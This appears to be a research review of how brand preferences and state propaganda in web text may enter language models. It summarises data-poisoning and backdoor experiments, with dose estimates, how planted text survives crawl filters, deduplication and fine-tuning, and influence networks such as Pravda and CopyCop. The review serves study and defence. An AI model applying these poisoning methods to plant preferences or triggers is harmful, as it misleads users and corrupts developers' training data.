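Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, asked three AI systems 250 questions about brands in five industries, five times each. The brand named most often was the same across all three systems for 57.2% of the questions in February 2026 and 60.8% in September. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which answered from memory, agreed more with each other than with Perplexity's system, which searches the web for every answer. Żatuchin is affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI. The paper notes that 55 of the questions already named one of the brands, which probably raised the agreement.

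The ranking of brands hardly changed between the two dates, with a rank correlation of 0.994. This is unsurprising, because Żatuchin requested the same model versions both times. But it means that website owners who use one model version for many months will keep publishing the same preference.

Models are least likely to choose unknown brands. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) had three models choose among ten skincare products that differed only in brand name. One brand was real and nine were invented, and the models chose the real one in all 670 valid trials. An earlier study, *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (2024), found that models tended to link local brands with negative attributes. The link was clear in GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B but very weak in Gemma-7B. It persisted when the researchers replaced the names with the phrases "global brand" and "local brand", so a shortage of text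 about particular local companies can't fully explain it.

These results fit Parikh's, even though Parikh's models often passed over the market leader. Brooks and Firefox are smaller than Nike and Chrome but are still established names with plenty of text about them. A new company with a good product would gain little from either tendency.

### Why a shared preference adds up

Suppose the ten air fryer makers each publish 100 lists that put their own brand first, and 1,000 site owners with no product to sell each ask a model for a list. If 60% of the owners' lists put brand A first and the rest are split evenly among the other nine brands, brand A comes first on 700 of the 2,000 lists and each rival on about 144. The makers' lists reduce brand A's share of first places from 60% to 35%, but it still comes first more often than any rival.

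The 60% figure is the low end of Parikh's range for single-brand answers, and a list of ten leaves more room for variety. Parikh found that when a model recommended several brands before picking one, its list included the brand it gave when asked to name one 83% of the time. A machine-written guide may therefore still include the market leader and show its slant mostly in the order of the products and the final verdict.

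Even the makers' lists may reflect some of the shared preference. A maker may tell a model to put its own air fryer first but let the model fill the other nine places. Across all ten makers' lists, the first places then cancel out because each brand comes first once, but the same brand tends to come second.

### How models come to share preferences

Machine-written guides could pass a preference from one generation of models to the next, but models can also pick it up in other ways. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Developers usually then train it on example conversations, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Many also add preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better.

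Parikh found that base models already connect the recommended brand with advice. The base version of Tulu 3, an open model, continued the words "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples. After "A well-known web browser is", it gave Chrome in 10. Buying guides are full of advice, so a large number of similar guides could strengthen this kind of association.

Preference training then moved the choice further. Parikh gave three open models a short list containing the commonly named brand and the commonly picked one, and measured the probability of each after every training stage. Supervised fine-tuning mostly left the balance unchanged, but preference training raised the picked brand's share by 11, 16 and 24 percentage points in the three models.

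The preference data contained almost no brand recommendations. In 260,000 pairs for one of the models, Parikh's search found only three where the answer rated better recommended the picked brand. The brand preference may instead come from the models that judge answers. Tulu 3's developers used GPT-4o as the judge, and preference training moved Tulu 3's picks 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14). The match is approximate because Parikh queried a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that judged the data.

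Models may therefore agree because they learned from similar human writing or because similar judges scored their answers, so their agreement is not evidence that they learned from each other's web pages. Parikh's stage-by-stage evidence comes from a single laboratory, but it suggests that a brand preference learned from web text has to persist through a later training stage that changes brand choices on its own.

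A model's output can also carry a preference without mentioning it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models to favour a particular animal, had them generate sequences of numbers, and then trained other models on those numbers. When both models started as copies of the same Pythia model, the second model acquired a clear preference for the animal in 97% of runs. When the two had different architectures, this happened in 14% of runs, and the animal's probability typically rose by 2.5 percentage points.

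In those experiments, all the additional training data came from one model with a strong preference. A web corpus mixes the output of many models with much more human writing, which should weaken any such signal. Tang and colleagues did not test brands, so hidden transfer through web text is possible but lacks direct evidence.

### Planting a preference on purpose

To find out how much one-sided text it takes to shift a model, researchers deliberately add such text to training data, which is known as data poisoning. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Yiming Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. For one test, 0.1% of the tokens came from dialogues in which an assistant always took the same side in a comparison, such as preferring HP printers to Epson ones. They wrote 50 product comparisons and 50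 factual ones, and in the factual ones the assistant always favoured the false answer.

After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did. The team did not try to plant preferences with a dose below 0.1%. It tested the 0.001% dose, for which the study is better known, only on a different behaviour, in which a hidden phrase made the model produce gibberish.

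The 100 comparisons also appear to have shared the planted 0.1% of the corpus. If so, each had about 1 million of the 100 million planted tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. The amount needed for a single brand preference would then be one-hundredth of the often-quoted 0.1%.

#### Several doses and five model sizes

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models of five sizes on 40 tokens per parameter, mixing in varying amounts of short texts favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For 20 new comparisons per pair of companies, they recorded how often a model gave a higher probability to the statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

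The largest base model preferred the promoted companies 52.5% of the time when trained without planted text and 71.5% of the time when planted text made up 0.1% of its training data, a shift of 19.0 points. After supervised fine-tuning on conversations without planted text, the shift fell to 2.6 points.

Graf and colleagues give each dose as a percentage, but the number of planted tokens can be calculated from that percentage and the model's size. The table arranges some of their results by number of planted tokens.

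| Planted tokens (approximate) | Model parameters | Share of training tokens | Shift in base model (points) | Shift after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 million | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 0.28 million | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 0.52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.60 million | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
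| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the base models, the number of planted tokens predicts the shift better than their share of the corpus does. Planting 2.6 to 2.8 million tokens shifted the 65-million-parameter and 709-million-parameter models by similar amounts, although the tokens made up ten times as large a share of the smaller model's corpus. Planting more than that shifted the models almost no further. Graf and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and their models are much smaller than commercial ones.

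After fine-tuning, the size of the model matters more than the amount of planted text. The largest model kept a shift of only two or three points whether its training data had contained half a million planted tokens or 52 million. With so few test comparisons, differences of a point or two between runs mean little, but a hundredfold increase in planted text clearly did not make up for the shift that fine-tuning removed.

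The results in the table come from texts formatted as chat transcripts, with labels for the user and the assistant. Without labels, the planted text shifted the largest base model almost as far, by 18.2 points, but the shift after fine-tuning was −0.3 points. A buying guide is more like this unlabelled text than a chat transcript, so its effect may also fade after fine-tuning.

Yiming Zhang and colleagues, however, found preferences that persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They wrote their dialogues in the formats of five existing chatbots, which may have helped the preferences carry over to conversation. Their largest model was also trained on only about 14 tokens per parameter, compared with 40 for Graf and colleagues' models. The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether size alone weakens a planted preference.

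Neither study used varied web pages. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts per run. At roughly 50 tokens per text, the largest dose repeated each one about 26,000 times. A thousand differently worded guides might teach a model a preference more effectively than repeated copies of a few texts, or less effectively because each guide also contains recipes, specifications and praise for other products.

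### Why 250 documents is not the answer

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not enough. Each document contained a normal passage, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The trained models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The same 250 documents worked for every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

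The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in that data, so the model had no other text from which to learn a different response to it. A popular air fryer, by contrast, has thousands of pages about it, and many of them favour its rivals. An article praising it changes the balance of existing evidence, so the result doesn't show that 250 such articles could make a chatbot recommend the air fryer.

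Another difference is that a trigger only has to set off one fixed behaviour, whereas a brand preference has to influence answers to questions about price, noise, cleaning and reliability, however users phrase them. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more data. They did not test whether the gibberish behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning or preference training. Continued training on clean text did weaken a related behaviour that switched the model's output from English to German.

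The amount needed to shift a model's preferences may also be roughly constant across model sizes, even if that amount is not 250 documents. In Graf and colleagues' study, similar numbers of planted tokens produced similar shifts in base models across a range of sizes. But fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models, and Souly and colleagues' experiments can't show how well a hidden trigger would have survived the same fine-tuning.

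### What one owner could supply

He, Govindan and colleagues traced 18 content-farm sites to one advertising account. The sites have between 8,358 and 26,316 posts each, and more than 290,000 in total. At an assumed 700 tokens per post, that is about 0.2 billion tokens. The table compares this with the amount needed to shift a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, under three assumptions.

| Assumption about what matters | Tokens needed | All of the owner's posts, compared with that amount |
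|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the corpus | 10 billion | 2% |
| 0.001% of the corpus | 100 million | Twice as much |
| A fixed 1 million tokens | 1 million | 200 times as much |

If 0.1% is the right threshold, it would take about 50 such owners to shift the model, all promoting the same brand and with none of their text filtered out. If a fixed million tokens is enough, one owner has far more text than necessary. The third assumption is the most speculative because it extends a pattern from models trained on at most 52 billion tokens to a corpus about 200 times larger.

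Filtering reduces the owner's advantage considerably. If all 18 sites rank low in Common Crawl, its limits allow at most 14,400 of their posts, or about 10 million tokens, into one snapshot. If 15% of that text passes a quality classifier, 1.5 million tokens remain. The sites cover subjects such as eggs and home decoration, so few posts are likely to recommend an air fryer. If one in 100 recommends the same brand, those posts total 15,000 tokens. The smallest dose Graf and colleagues tested was larger, at about 26,000 tokens, and it moved their smallest base model by 3.0 points.

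Many unrelated site owners could together supply more. If 10,000 surviving guides each contain 100 tokens recommending the same air fryer, they add up to a million tokens of praise for it. They would be a small part of a corpus with billions of documents. The shared tendencies of a few widely used models could produce this text as a side effect, so no single owner would have to pay for it. Guides that favour other brands would offset some of it, and fine-tuning might remove most of its influence.

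Advertisers without websites of their own could post comments on other people's. Graf and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of crawled pages accept comments, that 71.9% of comments on those pages survive extraction and that 5.5% of the extracted pages pass a version of Olmo 3's filters. Together, these figures mean that a comment could reach the training data through about 0.13% of all crawled pages. At that rate, placing 250 comments would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, and placing a million tokens of 50-token comments would take attempts on about 15 million. The team tested this in simulations and did not post on live sites.

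Unlike ordinary display advertising, an affiliate's recommendation can enter a corpus because it is part of the article. Graf and colleagues found that the text of automatically placed advertisements does not appear in the plain text that crawlers and extractors produce.

NVIDIA rephrases crawled pages with a model for Nemotron-CC. When Graf and colleagues tested this kind of rewriting, it removed cruder kinds of poisoning such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies and products survived. Plain commercial claims look like information, so a rewriting model is unlikely to drop them.

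### Topics with little other text

The amount of text needed to shift a model may depend on how much the corpus already contains about a product. Suppose a corpus has 1 billion tokens about air fryers and 5 million about electric egg peelers. Adding a million tokens praising one brand would make up 0.1% of the text about air fryers but about 17% of the text about egg peelers. A small company in a neglected market might therefore influence a model with an amount of text that would be useless to an air fryer maker. Graf and colleagues make a similar point about languages with little online text, where an attacker could more easily supply a large share of the text.

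Evidence about factual beliefs complicates this. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on text that contained false facts. The models' beliefs shifted more on concrete facts that appear often in ordinary text than on specialised ones. If preferences behave the same way, those about rare subjects may be hard to shift despite the lack of competing text, perhaps because the model has learned too little about these subjects to connect a new claim with the questions people ask.

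The models also changed their answers in steps. In the heaviest condition, a visible shift appeared after about 100,000 tokens, and further exposure did not change beliefs at a steady rate. Graf and colleagues' results look smoother, but they are averages over many comparisons, and an average can rise gradually even when each answer flips suddenly. A brand with slightly too little text behind it might therefore gain nothing on a particular question, even though a little more text could change the answer completely.

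## Political slant from state-run and partisan sites

A state that runs a hundred news sites wants all of them to support its policies. Each site added to a coordinated political network like this increases the overall slant. A content farm funded by advertising has no such aim, so the slants of its articles can cancel out across its sites.

Other publishers can offset that slant. For example, a corpus with pro-Russian articles about the war in Ukraine also contains many articles from Ukrainian, European and American newspapers. A network has more influence on subjects that few others write about and in languages with little text online.

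### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites unrelated to the Russian newspaper Pravda. It began publishing in 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open model for European languages, reports that the French government agency Viginum exposed the network, which it called Portal Kombat, in February 2024 and counted over 190 sites.

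The most often quoted figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, comes from the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation (The Daily Declaration, 2025). The group estimated that the network published more than 10,000 articles a day, or about 3.6 million a year. It considered this an underestimate because its sample left out some of the most active sites. The network covered at least 46 languages.

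Most of this text began as human writing. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard found that the sites produce nothing original but collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network then translates it in bulk, so software supplied the wording in most of the languages. The translations count as machine-written only if a language model produced them. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), states that the network uses AI tools but gives no figure for how much of the text they produce.

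Translation also helps the text survive deduplication, because a program that compares wording treats one article in 46 languages as 46 unrelated documents.

### CopyCop and imitation local papers

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, uses language models much more heavily. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), by the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, describes 12 sites that posed as American, British and French news outlets and had published over 19,000 articles by March 2024. The company found that the operators copied stories from outlets such as Fox News, Al Jazeera and the French newspaper La Croix, and used a model to translate and rewrite them. Most of the sites appeared to post automatically every hour.

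The operators sometimes published their instructions to the program by mistake. More than 90 articles on one site contained the same request to rewrite a story from a conservative position against the policies of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Another instruction was to present Republicans, Donald Trump and Russia, among others, favourably, and Democrats, Joe Biden and large corporations, among others, unfavourably. An instruction like this slants every article the program rewrites in the same direction, whatever the original reporter's views.

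The network then registered 120 new sites in three days in May 2024, and it invented over 1,000 author profiles, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders*. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts at least 300 more sites set up between January and September 2025, including 141 that posed as French outlets. The report names John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, as the likely operator, with support from Russian military intelligence. The company also found signs that he runs his own copies of Meta's Llama 3 with the safety restrictions removed.

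Most CopyCop articles are machine-written, but people wrote many of the most slanted ones. In 2024 Recorded Future found a smaller set of articles that people had written for particular targets, such as a false story that Ukraine's president had bought a former home of King Charles. The machine-rewritten news mainly makes the sites look like working newspapers. Of 35 sites aimed at American readers in 2025, 29 had so far published only rewritten news, including entertainment and lifestyle stories, and none of the network's own fabrications. CopyCop's machine-written text is therefore probably much less slanted overall than its best-known stories.

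*Generative propaganda*, a study of one propaganda site with ties to Russia, compared its articles from before and after it adopted generative AI. The site published more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects afterwards. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Persuading readers is not evidence of an effect on AI models, but the study shows that a propagandist can publish more without an obvious loss of quality.

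Those 35 sites present themselves as local news portals, although they mostly cover national and international affairs. An earlier NewsGuard report linked Dougan to 167 sites that posed as local papers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. American political groups also run imitation local papers. Recorded Future's counts exclude these papers, so they don't measure how much of the papers' text a model wrote. If groups on both sides run such sites, their slants should partly cancel in a national corpus, as those of rival air fryer makers' lists do, but they may not cancel on the politics of a single town, where only one such site may exist.

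### What Common Crawl has collected

DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from several influence operations. It then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chat training, would complete known articles word for word when given their first sentence. A model that can do so was almost certainly trained on the text.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
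| Pravda's English-language site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | No large test possible, because most of the text is newer than the model's data |
| One article by the Russian state outlet RT | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No match |
| News pages of Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites | No article text in the pages checked | No match |
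| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Some almost word for word |

Pravda's English-language site had 37 pages in the archive in November 2024. An increase to 40,000 in a year implies more than 3,000 pages per monthly snapshot, over three times the 2022 limit for the lowest-ranked domains, so either the domain had risen in Common Crawl's ranking or the limits had changed. A sitemap also helps the crawler find the site's pages. The online journal Riddle reports that Viginum found links to Pravda domains inserted into Wikipedia articles, which could raise a domain's rank if Common Crawl counts such links.

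The 40,000 pages equal about one page in 54,000 of the September 2026 snapshot. At an assumed 500 tokens each, they hold about 20 million tokens. If a quality classifier kept 7% to 11% of them, the rates estimated earlier for news, 1.4 to 2.2 million tokens would remain. Similar amounts of planted text shifted small base models in the experiments by Graf and colleagues, but all of that text concerned a few pairs of companies. Pravda's articles cover all kinds of news, so many fewer tokens would address any one question.

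DFRLab's audit found Pravda's pages in an archive that many developers use, but did not trace them into any training corpus. This does not establish DFRLab's broader conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" and that the pages will almost certainly skew future models. In the test with Reliable Russian News, Meta's model could not reproduce any of the site's text, even though nearly 10,000 of its pages were archived. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

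The successful tests also don't establish the exact source, because RT's article and the press releases probably appeared on other sites. A model memorizes a text better the more copies its training data contains. Completing an article also doesn't amount to endorsing it, since a base model continues whatever text it is given, and a chatbot built from it might reject the article's claims.

The archived Glassbridge news pages had no article text because they load it through scripts, as many shops do with their product reviews.

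DFRLab did not look for CopyCop. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembles a much larger collection, of 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb2. Large amounts of state media text therefore pass the filters of two widely used corpora. The total does not measure slant, because the governments behind the outlets disagree with one another, and most of the articles probably predate the spread of language models.

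### Chinese state media in training data

The strongest evidence that state-produced text can change a model comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines six studies that trace such text from a training corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots.

#### Matching documents in an open corpus

They began with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Chinese leader Xi Jinping. They compared these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a cleaned and deduplicated corpus built from Common Crawl. Two documents counted as a match if their five-word runs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2. At that threshold, documents of equal length share about a fifth of their runs. Deduplication would almost never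 remove such a pair, because the similarity MinHash measures would be only about 0.11.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus, matched state text. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.3% to 24.0% depending on the leader or institution.

The team notes that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to one. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because it counts documents from any site that share some wording with state media, but only pages from Wikipedia's own domain. When the researchers also counted Wikipedia by shared wording, the ratio fell to 12 to one.

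Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain. The rest came from other sites that had copied or quoted the state's wording. A developer who blocked official Chinese outlets would therefore have kept most of this text.

#### Adding state text to a model

Waight and colleagues measured the effect of such text by further pretraining versions of Llama 2 13B, a model that had seen very little Chinese. One version was trained on scripted news, another on state-controlled media news that covered similar subjects and dates but had no government script, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. The team then trained every version to follow instructions with the same English examples and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China.

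After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o judged its answers about the Chinese government more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made its answers more favourable, but by less. Part of the shift therefore comes from Chinese text in general, and the government's scripts add to it. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages both answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

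This lean persisted after the model learned to follow instructions, whereas fine-tuning removed most of the brand preferences Graf and colleagues planted. The experiment's design may explain some of the difference, because the scripted articles came at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence, and made up much of the Chinese the model had seen. The team presents the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, not as a copy of how companies train their models.

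#### The same question in two languages

The training data of commercial models is private, so the researchers looked for indirect signs. If a model learned about Chinese politics partly from Chinese state media, its answers in Chinese should be more favourable to China than its answers in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated to hide the original language. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, for questions that were not about China.

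With a language model as the judge, the share ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT gave similar results.

The models could also complete distinctive phrases from state media. Given the first ten words of a 20-word phrase, they produced a close match for the rest in 3% to almost 10% of cases, at least as often as they did for common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

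The gap between languages has other possible causes. Chinese speakers who write freely about their country may also be more favourable to it than English speakers are, and a developer may tune its model differently for each language. The team also compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Models asked in that language gave more pro-government answers for countries with less press freedom, but this correlation could also have other causes. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is conclusive alone, but argue that state influence best explains the six results together.

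Most of their audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the team, reports that the main results hold for models current in 2026. Across 38 countries, press freedom and pro-government answers had a correlation of −0.89. Newer models completed the state phrases far more often than earlier ones, but they also memorised more ordinary web text, so the increase is not evidence that developers now use more state media. The same team ran the repeat with the same methods, so it tests newer models but does not independently confirm the original results.

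#### What carries over to machine-written text

People wrote nearly all of this material. The newest collection in CulturaX dates from January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. The studies therefore show that coordinated publishing can influence a model's answers, but they did not test whether machine-written propaganda does too.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a large amount of text, repeats its key phrases consistently, and writes in a language that few other countries use. Chinese newspapers that follow a script repeat the same phrases, while CopyCop's model rewords each story. Rewording gets more copies past deduplication, but the less consistent phrasing could weaken their influence. The rewritten articles could still teach a consistent opinion. No experiment has compared scripted and reworded articles at equal volume.

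### The dispute over "LLM grooming"

The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing text so that language models will repeat it. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the group describes the Pravda network as grooming with the "potential intent" of influencing chatbots, though others have made the claim less cautiously.

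The evidence for intent is indirect. One of the network's sites attracts fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder, very few for so large an operation. The open sitemap is a weaker sign, because ordinary publishers provide sitemaps too. NewsGuard also quotes Dougan, who told a Moscow audience in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI." His remark is poor evidence of what Pravda's operators want, because he runs CopyCop.

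#### NewsGuard's audit

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports NewsGuard's audit of ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in about 34% of their answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no useful response in 18%, according to Gizmodo's breakdown. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly.

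An earlier NewsGuard audit of stories from Dougan's imitation local papers found a similar rate, about one third. Every question in both audits was about a story the networks were known to have spread, so neither figure measures the chance that an ordinary user will encounter Russian propaganda.

#### The reply

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found far lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each one four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) repeated a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

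Pravda links appeared only in answers to narrow questions:

| Type of question | Number of questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims from Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Well-known claims that major outlets had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the pattern to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable information. A chatbot that searches for an obscure claim may find only the sites that invented or spread it. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

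They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions or scoring rules, for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it. The choice of questions probably accounts for some of the gap between 34% and 5%. The two audits also tested different chatbots, and the second came several weeks after NewsGuard's findings were reported in the news, which gave developers time to block Pravda's sites.

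The lower figure is limited too, because it rests on only 13 questions, and repeating a question mostly shows how consistent a chatbot is. Gemini repeated a falsehood in 13.5% of its answers, so the average hides a difference between products. The researchers call their study preliminary.

#### Training or live search

The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest, because an operator can create or fill a data void on purpose by publishing on neglected subjects. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may have tried to influence chatbots this way. Lawfare explains how fabricated stories can spread through fringe sites until they dominate the search results for their own key terms. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda deliberately exploits data voids,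 because it translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, including stories that Western media also cover.

Both audits mainly tested live search. A cited link shows that the chatbot found a page while answering, but a claim learned in training could appear without one. At least 17 of the 21 false answers that Alyukov and colleagues recorded did not use a Pravda link as support. Those answers may have come from other web pages or from training, or the model may have made them up. The audit could not separate these causes.

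Testing for a training effect would require questioning models with search switched off, ideally comparing one trained on Pravda's text with an otherwise identical one trained without it. DFRLab's audit avoids live search by using a base model, but that model predates most of the network's output. The evidence so far shows that Pravda's pages reach chatbots through search and that crawlers now collect them in growing numbers, but not that the pages have changed a model's weights.

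### Small languages and neglected subjects

The same number of articles makes up a larger share of the news text in a language that has less of it. If a network published 50,000 articles in each of two languages, and the corpus held 100 million other news pages in one and a million in the other, the network would supply 0.05% of the news pages in the first language and 4.8% in the second. For this reason, DFRLab expects the imbalance from Pravda to be clearer outside English.

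A government that controls its country's media has a further advantage if few people elsewhere write in the language, because there is little foreign reporting to compete with its version. A foreign network lacks this advantage. Pravda's Latvian pages, for example, compete with a free Latvian press. Pravda's pages could still make up a sizeable share of a corpus if that press publishes little or blocks crawlers, as many reputable publishers do.

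Slanted text in one language can also affect a model's answers in others. When Waight and colleagues added scripted Chinese news to their model's training data, its answers became more favourable to China in other languages too, most clearly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles. Untranslated propaganda in a widely used language might therefore affect answers in a smaller language with a similar script.

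In 2025 CopyCop expanded into smaller markets, adding sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili and spreading stories aimed at Armenia and Moldova, Recorded Future reports. Language models make this expansion cheap because the operator no longer has to hire writers for each language.

Subjects with little coverage are vulnerable for the same reason. DFRLab chose RT's article on supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine partly because outlets outside Russia had written little about the claim. In the first days after a fabricated story appears, a search on the subject may find only that story. By the time a model trains on those pages, fact-checkers have often published a rebuttal, so the training data may contain both. Stories too obscure for anyone to debunk go uncorrected, although users seldom ask about them.

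Developers can exclude known sources from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* leaves out domains that the European Union has sanctioned, and treats the Pravda network as one of them. Such a list misses text that has spread to other sites, as most of the Chinese state wording in CulturaX had. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders checked 2,183 search results in nine languages for recurring Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist of propaganda sites missed most of the documents that supported such a narrative, because many were on mainstream sites. The researchers recommend judging each page by its content, separately for each language. This is hardest in languages for which a developer has few speakers to train or check a filter that does this.
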